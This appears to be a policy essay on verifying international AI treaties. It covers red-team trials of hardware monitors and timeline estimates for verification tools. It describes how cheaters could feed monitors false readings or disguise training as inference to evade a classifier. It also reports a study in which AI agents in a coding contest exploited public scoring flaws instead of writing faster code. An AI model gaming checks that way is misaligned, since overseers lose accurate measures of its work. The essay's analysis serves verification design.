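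The experiment assumes that the readings are genuine, which would require secure hardware. Rahman warns in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* that weaknesses in Nvidia's software, or in any operating system running beside the AI work, could let a cheat supply false readings. Rahman's follow-up project therefore uses separate sensors, including a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. The listed parts, including the computer to be monitored, cost about $13,000, so other teams could afford to repeat the work.

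Rahman and Tajdari have invited other researchers to try to defeat their classifier. Outside attacks would make the test stronger, because Rahman and Tajdari designed all the existing ones themselves. *Fides* also mentions an open competition, run by the Compute Verification Project, on distinguishing inference from training. No rules or results seem to be public.

The organisers of an open competition would also have to protect the scoring. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, studied contests to write fast code for AI chips. Because the scoring code was public, entrants could exploit its flaws instead of writing faster code. Governments would learn very little about the mechanism from a verification contest with the same problem, even if many entrants won.

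### The terms of a trial

The parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a defeat. A device fails if it reports compliance while the attackers carry out a violation, or if it leaks the host's secrets. It also fails if attackers can trick it into reporting a violation when the host has complied, since a state looking for an excuse to leave a treaty might want such a report.

The definition of a successful attack also has to match the mechanism's purpose. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a network tap meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving a data centre, not the work itself. Attackers who ran a hidden job but got no results out would not have defeated the tap, although they would have shown that the treaty needs another mechanism.

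It is harder to decide how much the attackers may slow down their own work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that training might take twice as long if the chips are run less intensively to make it look like inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that such disguises are uneconomic at frontier scale. They are probably right about companies, but a state that expects a decisive advantage may not care much about the expense. The rules should therefore set a maximum slowdown. For example, the attackers might win if they can train an agreed model within three times the usual time without raising an alarm.

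The attackers should have everything a state could get, including the full design, the source code and enough spare units to take some apart. They also need cooperation from the people running the data centre, because a government can order its companies to help it cheat. Many of the computer security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said this threat differs from the ones they usually consider. A team that spent its time sneaking past the host's guards would not be testing for it.

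A British cyber-defence programme gives some idea of the budget for a red team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) has a separate track for red-team applicants, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) puts the award at £2 million to £3 million. That would pay for 10 to 15 engineers for a year if each cost £200,000. A state could spend far more, so this budget is better treated as a minimum.

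ARIA wants its red team to use AI tools, and a treaty trial should allow them too. The published result would have to list the AI models the attackers used. If a much better model came out six months later, that would be a good reason to repeat the trial.

The red team's time limit should be at least as long as the longest gap between inspections, because the host would have the equipment to itself for that long. Even this favours the defenders, since a state could practise on spare units for years.

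A device that fails a trial should have to pass a new one after its builder fixes the flaw, preferably against some new attackers. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, retraining made the classifier catch every disguise it had examples of, but some of the next round's disguises still got through. If the device is already in use, the parties also need a fallback agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or switching off the affected chips. Otherwise the other governments would have to choose between ignoring the flaw and abandoning the treaty.

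### A team for each government

Each government would probably insist on sending its own attackers, because it would suspect a rival's team of lacking skill or hiding a flaw. A neutral team would still be useful. Baker and colleagues think that provers may more easily trust a third-party verifier to act in good faith, but that third parties may take longer to set up and would lack major states' intelligence capabilities. The same is probably true of third-party attackers.

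Each government could attack the device privately while a neutral team attacks it under rules that allow more disclosure. The governments would report only whether they were willing to rely on the device, so neither would have to reveal its methods. But a government could then stall the treaty by rejecting every device without giving a reason. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a government that rejects a device to demonstrate the defeat in front of witnesses. The witnesses would watch the device report compliance during a planted violation, but they wouldn't need to learn how the attack worked.

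Cankaya's tap would make the governments' task easier because neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier's team would mainly look for ways to tamper with the verifier's processor, and the prover's team would look for ways it could leak secrets. Both teams would still have to examine the shared fibres and splitters.

None of this forces a government to report what its attackers find. It may prefer to keep a flaw for its own cheating. Let V be the value of keeping the flaw, L the loss if the rival exploits it, and q the chance that the rival finds it too. Reporting is the better choice if

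q × L > V.

Having two good teams attack the same device raises q, so each government has more reason to report a flaw when it knows the other is looking. The condition also suggests that obvious flaws are the most likely to be reported. A government may well keep a flaw secret if it thinks only its own experts could have found it, and the most dangerous flaws could be of this kind.

Publishing flaws would also help cheaters, especially when engineers can't repair the equipment quickly. Baker and colleagues suggest perhaps opening some details to public examination and keeping others confidential, so that a potential cheater has to worry about both known and unknown mechanisms.

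When to publish a red-team trial's findings probably depends on whether governments already rely on the device. A prototype such as Lucid's protects very little, so publishing its flaws does little harm and helps other builders avoid them. For a deployed system, the parties could immediately announce the version tested, the attackers' budget and whether the attack succeeded. The technical details could go to both governments at the same time and be published after the repair. If only one government knew about a flaw before the repair, it could use it to cheat.

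### What thirty failed attacks would prove

Suppose that 30 attackers try to defeat a device and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance s of success, the probability of 30 failures is

(1 − s)^30.

This is 5% when s is about 9.5%. The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failed attempts.

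Attempts are rarely independent, however. If the 30 attackers belong to five teams whose members share ideas, the trial may provide little more evidence than five independent attempts. Five failed attempts show only that the success rate is below about 45%.

The larger problem is that a success rate describes a typical attempt, while a state can keep trying and then reuse whatever works. Suppose one team in a hundred would find a particular flaw. There is a 74% chance that 30 independent teams would all miss it. If they did, the trial would put the success rate below 10%. But a state that could make 300 attempts of the same quality would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and could then use it repeatedly with a success rate close to 100%.

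Rahman and Tajdari's results show the same thing in practice. In round five, the attackers chose methods based on what they had learned about how the classifier worked, rather than making more attempts of the kind that had failed in round four.

More testing can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification technology that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. A clean result means that a particular team, with a certain budget and level of access, found no way to defeat one version of the device in the time allowed.

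Organisers can make that result more informative by measuring the team's skill. They could plant ten flaws in the test units without telling the attackers. A team that finds nine has probably searched well, but if it finds only two, its failure to find any real flaws is weak evidence that the device is secure. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so a good score doesn't prove that the team is as skilled as a state agency.

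Two teams' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. If one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same, a common estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six may remain. The estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. It would be meaningless if a government hid some of its discoveries, so the neutral team might have to split into two groups for this test.

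### Should the gate be strict?

One objection to the gate is that private red teams may be much weaker than state agencies. A device could withstand a security firm with £3 million and still be defeated by a government within weeks. This seriously limits what a pass means, but a failure is still informative because a state can almost certainly defeat any device that the firm can. Even a weak team can therefore keep bad devices out of a treaty. Giving the team the design and the host's cooperation also saves it from spending its budget on things that a state would already have.

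Another objection is that a strict gate could delay mechanisms that would be useful despite their flaws. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43% of cases using the hardest disguise after retraining, so it would fail almost any gate. But under the deterrence condition in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 43% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught were more than about 2.3 times the expected gain. Many governments might meet that condition.

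But if the cheater could reduce the chance of detection to 6%, as the best disguise in round five did, the penalty would have to be about 17 times the gain to deter cheating. Negotiators who had relied on the 43% figure would have set penalties far too low.

The objection is much weaker if red-team trials are required only for relying on a device, not for installing it. Governments could install an untested power meter tomorrow and use its readings to decide where to send inspectors, but they shouldn't agree to limits that depend on that meter alone. Early installation would also produce data on false alarms while the red team tried to defeat the meter.

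Red-team trials should test inspectors as well as equipment, because inspectors can make mistakes and a host can mislead them. A volunteer host could hide some chips in a large building and see whether a team of inspectors finds them. Whistleblower programmes would be harder to test, because a person who reports a staged violation hasn't had to betray anyone.

Another reason not to reject every mechanism that fails alone is that verification can have several layers. Baker and colleagues note that avoiding one check can expose a cheat to another. A state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, whose staff could then report it. Similarly, an interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally know about a change to an existing chip's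 design.

A red team should therefore record how many people its attack would involve and what they would have to buy. An attack that three engineers can carry out with ordinary tools is a much worse sign than one that needs 300 people in four companies. The mechanism alone might fail against either attack, but a whistleblower programme would have a good chance of exposing the larger conspiracy. The red team should also attack the layers together, in case one trick defeats several of them.

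Repeating the trials would remove some of the remaining uncertainty. A pass could expire after a year, or sooner if engineers change the device or someone publishes a relevant new attack. At ARIA's prices, testing ten mechanisms a year with two teams each would cost £40 million to £60 million. That is a lot for a research field but a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre.

A government that wanted to weaken the treaty could also abuse expiry dates by refusing to send its red team and letting the passes lapse. The rules could prevent this by keeping each pass in force until the next trial is complete, unless someone demonstrates a way to defeat the verification method before then.

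## How many years until verification withstands a hostile state

Published estimates of how long verification will take to be ready range from no time to 12 years. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could enter AI companies without waiting for new technology. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecast from early 2026, allows 6 to 12 years for major data centres to switch to tamper-proof chips.

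Other estimates fall in between. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to Plan A, puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year research programme. *New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invites designs deployable within one to five years.

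Most of this spread arises because the authors were answering different questions, so the table lists what each expects to be ready, against which opponent, and under what assumptions about money and politics. A dash means the source gives no answer.

| Source and date | Time | What would be ready | Against whom | Funding and political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | At once | Inspectors who count chips | States | Strong political will and access to sites |
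| AI Frontiers, August 2026 | At once | Inspectors inside AI companies | States | Both governments grant full access |
| Baker and colleagues, July 2025 | Little preparation | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | States, with unclear effectiveness | — |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board, June 2025 | Today or the near future | Checks on the amount, use and location of compute | — | — |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, April 2026 | A few months | A demonstration network tap | No attacker yet | A small engineering team |
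| *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, June 2026 | Weeks or months to deploy, as a goal | Taps and audit rooms for existing data centres | States that fear being caught | — |
| Lucid Computing, 2026 | 18 months | A monitoring system for two servers | An independent red team | A government-funded host |
| *Introducing Plan A*, July 2026 | 1–2 years | Technology for monitoring declared data centres | The United States and China, each trying to cheat | Both governments want a deal |
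| Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | Under 2 years | One tested FlexHEG design, ready to retrofit | States | Strong political will |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 1–3 years | A tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips | States that admit inspectors | 2–10 person-years of work |
| IFP, August 2025 | 3 years | A prototype at readiness level 5 or 6, for industry to finish | Sophisticated attackers | About $30 million |
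| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 3 years | A proof of concept for zero-knowledge proofs of training | A developer who lies about training | — |
| *New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* | 1–5 years | Firmware updates and retrofits | Preferably states | Research grants |
| CNAS, January 2024 | 18 months–4 years | AI chips hardened against tampering | Three settings, up to openly adversarial | Serious effort by leading chip firms |
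| Harack and colleagues, July 2025 | Within a few years | Verification of rules for data centres | States, on pessimistic assumptions | Serious effort and major investment |
| *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, April 2026 | Several years | Taps on all traffic, including traffic between chips | States | — |
| Ansari, April 2026 | 5½–8 years | Widespread chips that meter their own work | States | Serious effort by leading chip firms |
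| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | 3–8 years | Retrofitted tamper-evident devices | States that admit inspectors | Substantial funding and help from chipmakers |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, early 2026 | 6–12 years | Tamper-proof chips in major data centres | States | Substantial funding and help from chipmakers |

None of these estimates includes the number of failed red-team trials it allows for. Those that explicitly concern state opponents refer to when a device designed to resist a state could exist, which may be years before anyone has good reason to believe it does resist one.

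### Different finish lines

Plan A's estimate of one to two years is shorter than the forecast's 6 to 12 because it covers only the time until the monitoring technology exists. The forecast allows 3 to 7 years to develop tamper-proof chips, then 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centres. The forecaster thinks firmware updates with weak security could be ready in months. Settling for tamper-evident retrofits and occasional inspections would take three or four years off the forecast's total.

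The long estimates are also less independent than they look. Ansari's figure adds four years for wide deployment to the CNAS development time, and Ansari attributes both numbers to CNAS. The forecaster also starts from CNAS, but derives from it an estimate of 4 to 8 years for fully tamper-proof chips, whereas the CNAS summary gives 18 months to 4 years for tamper evidence and tamper-proofing together. Four rows of the table therefore depend heavily on one team's estimates from January 2024.

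The forecaster then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, but is unsure about this. That estimate seems generous, because the same article reports that work on FlexHEG has stalled and no project is active.

Harack and colleagues' estimate of a "few years" fits most of the table, and their detailed ratings allow for five years. Baker and colleagues give no number of years for chips, taps and sensors, saying only that states could probably get around these tools until researchers make substantial progress. A negotiator can't plan with that, but declining to give a number may be the most defensible position, since nobody has yet seen a complete system under serious attack.

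An estimate that assumes serious effort also applies only once that effort begins. The shortest CNAS estimate would have run out in July 2025, and Scher and Thiergart's two-year estimate in November 2026. Neither prediction has really failed, because the effort they assumed never began. FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but chip companies have not led the work on tamper protection, which CNAS seems to have expected them to do.

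Progress so far suggests how fast the field moves without such an effort. Amodo Design dates the field's start to a 2020 paper published a month before GPT-3. Six years later the field has pilots, but IFP judges in a 2026 report on automated AI research that none of the main technologies is mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, "by some optimistic measures", and finds that no organisation has a mandate to get the tools ready in time.

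### Whether a treaty needs new chips

Disagreement remains after allowing for the different definitions of success, and the largest part of it is about new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes two kinds of off-switch. The first, which the same team had proposed earlier as the fastest to deploy, would run in firmware and use security hardware that chips already have. The second, which they now propose, would build thousands of security blocks into future chips, each of which would check that the owner still has permission to use the chip. They consider the second much more secure, because a physical attack on the firmware version might need to succeed at only one point.

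Cankaya's *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verification can work without such chips. If taps and cross-checks are enough, verification doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture every one to two years, so a security feature that misses one design has to wait for the next. The forecaster then adds 3 to 5 years for owners to replace their old chips. The forecaster also cites an estimate that retrofitted FlexHEG parts would take 2 to 4 years to deploy if integration goes smoothly.

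The case against relying on retrofits is that nobody has shown they are good enough. The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would want at least one of three things before being confident that checks on inference would substantially slow training with today's algorithms:

- proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of the computation
- memory wipes every few minutes
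- recomputation that leaves less than 0.01% of the output's capacity for hidden messages.

The author knows of no prototype that reaches any of these thresholds. Amodo calculates that wiping an AI server's working memory would take 43 minutes, so wiping it every few minutes is not yet possible. On their largest model, Rinberg and colleagues limited hidden messages to just under 0.5% of capacity, which could still be fifty times too much. Bit-exact recomputation might meet the third threshold, so fully demonstrating it on a working server would be strong evidence of whether the short estimates are realistic.

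The answer also depends on what the treaty is for. Retrofits that pass such tests are probably enough for a treaty meant to detect cheating while inspectors have access. If the chips must stay under control after a government expels the inspectors, the treaty needs hardware that can disable itself, and negotiators should plan on the longer estimates.

### How many rounds of attack and repair

IFP's 2026 report compares verification developers to software developers, who must keep fixing their products as people find new exploits. There is no agreement on how many rounds of attacks and fixes are enough. The hardware of IBM's 4758 security module withstood years of attacks by Anderson's group. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier looked strong after four rounds, but in the fifth it missed 94% of the cases that used one disguise.

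Suppose, for illustration, that a device has a one-in-three chance of passing each trial. On average it would need three trials, but the chance that it needs more than three is (2/3)³, or about 30%, and the chance that it needs more than five is about 13%. A schedule that allows for only three trials therefore has a fair chance of running years late. The true odds may be worse, because a design with a basic flaw will keep failing however often engineers patch it.

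The number of rounds of attack and repair matters more if the treaty needs new chips. Suppose each attack takes six months. If engineers can fix a tap in another six, three failures add three years. Fixing a flaw in a chip's circuits may have to wait two years for the next generation, in which case three failures would add seven and a half years. This is a strong argument for building as much of the verification equipment as possible from hardware that engineers can reprogram.

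### What money and AI can speed up

More money would clearly help now. IFP calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck, since a rack-scale AI system can cost over $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Longview Philanthropy expected to award $2 million to $10 million in total through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, and the low end of that range wouldn't cover one $3 million rack.

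Funding is particularly effective on problems with a clear measure of success. IFP cites the ZPrize competitions, which distributed over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with gains of up to 150 times in one category. Funders can also pay several teams to try different designs at once, so that one failure doesn't force everyone to start over.

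AI systems can write much of the software, search designs for flaws and optimise proofs. They can't shorten a year-long false-alarm trial to a month, and they would have less effect on factory lead times or on how quickly technicians can fit taps in a working data centre. They also help attackers. Each government would want its own engineers to understand the final design, especially if a rival's AI model had written it.

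Political choices that speed up early work on verification can cause delays later. IFP wants the US government closely involved because that would bring in the leading AI companies. It accepts that this may reduce other countries' confidence in the technology because it considers speed more important for now. That is reasonable for a first prototype, but China would then need extra time to examine an American design before relying on it, and might ask for changes that require another round of testing.

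### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is for a retrofit system of taps, recomputation and memory wipes. Every duration is an assumption, chosen to show how the steps add up. In this scenario, the device fails two red-team trials and passes the third. Month 0 is January 2027, and funding is plentiful from the start.

| Step | Assumed length | In sequence | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
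| Research and a complete prototype | 18 months | Months 0–18 | Months 0–18 |
| Attack 1 | 6 months | 18–24 | 6–12, on early parts |
| Repair 1 | 6 months | 24–30 | 12–18 |
| Attack 2 | 6 months | 30–36 | 18–24 |
| Repair 2 | 6 months | 36–42 | 24–30 |
| Attack 3, which fails to defeat the device | 6 months | 42–48 | 30–36 |
| Examination by both governments | 6 months | 48–54 | 30–36 |
| Manufacture | 12 months | 54–66 | 24–36 |
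| Installation in most data centres | 24 months | 66–90 | 30–54 |

The work takes seven and a half years if the steps are done in sequence, ending in mid-2034, or four and a half years if they overlap, ending in mid-2031. With the overlaps, governments could start relying on the first fitted sites in January 2030, as soon as the device passes its third trial.

The overlap wastes money if the design fails, because factories start production before testing is complete. Suppose the third attack succeeds and exposes a flaw that needs new hardware. Another repair and attack would take a year, and manufacture and installation would have to start again. With the same pattern of overlaps, the project would finish after 66 months, three years earlier than the 102 months it would take in sequence, but governments would have wasted a lot of equipment. If a software update could fix the flaw, installation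 could continue and the overlapped schedule might still end in month 54.

The schedule also limits how much AI assistance can help. If AI halved the time for research and repairs, the most intellectual steps, but not for the others, the sequence would shrink from 90 months to 75. That would save only a sixth of the total, less than half of what overlapping the steps saves.

With new chips, the total rises to ten and a half years, because a two-year wait for the next chip generation replaces the year of manufacture, and the four years Ansari allows for deployment replace the two years of installation. This is within the forecaster's range of 6 to 12 years.

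### How this compares with forecasts of AI progress

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the first site in the overlapped schedule would be ready at least two years too late.

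Plan A, published four months earlier, sets its US-China deal in 2029. AI Futures Project wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in that scenario if the two governments had not acted. A 2029 deal seemed to leave ample time for one to two years of preparation. If the most important year is 2027, there is much less time, and even a crash programme that started now might have little more than a prototype by then.

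Other forecasts leave more time. According to IFP, OpenAI aims for a true automated researcher by March 2028, while a simple model from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, projects that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. The overlapped schedule would finish just before 2032, and the sequential one two years after. But IFP cites a METR trend in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so 2032 now looks rather late.

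These forecasts could be wrong. IFP reports that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a new, steeper trend. Automating research might also not speed up progress much if chips or data become the bottleneck. But a plan meant to guard against the faster forecasts is a poor one if it works only when the slower forecasts are right.

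The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, so an agreement could change them. The first restrictions can therefore begin before verification tools are finished, with cruder checks supporting them in the meantime. The tools have to be finished before cheating overwhelms those checks.

### Algorithmic progress while the tools are being built

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

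This is a problem for a treaty based on compute thresholds. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

IFP suggests that g may be at least 10. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts it at about 6. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below that limit after two years if g is 10, or about two years and seven months if g is 6. After four or five years, it would fall below 10^22, where the draft requires no approval. By then, installation would be nearly finished under the overlapped schedule, but the hardware would still be in production under the sequential one.

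Regulators have sometimes worried that a fixed compute threshold will become too low. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 as training runs grow. According to Kaplan, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed several models that advanced the frontier in 2026. A rule meant to hold back a particular capability needs a threshold that falls over time.

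A falling threshold makes verification harder, because smaller hidden clusters start to matter. A margin of error in the chip count that is acceptable in 2027 may be far too large by 2031. The taps and enclosures could also pass every red-team trial while enforcing a limit that has become too high to restrain anyone.

Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is the best argument against the pessimistic calculation. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. A treaty that restricted these experiments would slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the treaty, and the MIRI draft would ban much of the research directly. IFP's tenfold figure also includes gains from better data and from how people use a model after its initial training, so it may overstate how quickly the compute requirement for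 training falls. Even so, a treaty could not safely keep the same compute threshold for a decade. It would need a procedure for lowering the threshold, or a rule that doesn't depend on one, such as inference-only operation.

Even that rule leaves hidden chips unaddressed. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The essay accepts that a deal between rivals who don't trust each other becomes impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate of a decade is therefore a weak reason to take longer to develop the verification tools.

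### Inspections and shutdowns in the meantime

AI Frontiers' proposal for "whole-lab inspection" is designed for the years before better equipment is ready. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could enter the data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. They could start with the jobs using the most compute and have AI agents search the logs for violations.

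Most of the records inspectors would need already exist. AI companies log their experiments, and according to AI Frontiers most also record their employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could also check compliance with rules that instruments can't yet verify, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research unsupervised. According to the commentary, such inspections could support many years of delay while engineers develop more sophisticated tools.

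The main weakness is that the inspected side keeps the logs. A company acting alone would struggle to hide a large training run from inspectors who can read all its records and talk to any of its staff. A government could build a separate laboratory with its own staff, or run secret work on military computers that no inspector may visit. AI Frontiers would rely on chip production records, satellite images and electricity use to find such projects. Those methods are much better at finding a very large data centre than a cluster of a few thousand chips.

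The other objection is that inspections would expose trade secrets. The AI Frontiers commentary replies that staff turnover, espionage and hacking already spread these secrets, so inspections would change less than companies fear. This is partly convincing, but IFP estimates that the United States still leads China by about eight months, which suggests that some secrets have kept their value. The commentary's comparison with nuclear inspections also has limits, because inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build them, while reading a company's code may reveal exactly how to train its next model. Spreading those methods would also make hidden chips more dangerous.

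Shutting down data centres avoids most of the secrecy problem but costs much more. IFP thinks governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or shutdowns. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

The case for interim measures depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, governments can wait for instruments that reveal less, but if the November forecasts are roughly right, waiting would leave them without an agreement during the years when one would matter most. Whole-lab inspection that began in January 2027 and stayed effective for three years would cover the period until the first sites in the overlapped schedule were ready.

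A mixed arrangement seems best. Inspectors would cover the companies and data centres that admit them, and any large site that refused would have to switch off its AI chips. Engineers could fit taps at the open sites from the start, but nobody would rely on the readings until the taps had passed their trials. Each site that later moved from inspectors to instruments would regain some secrecy, so the companies that most disliked the inspections would have good reason to help finish the equipment.
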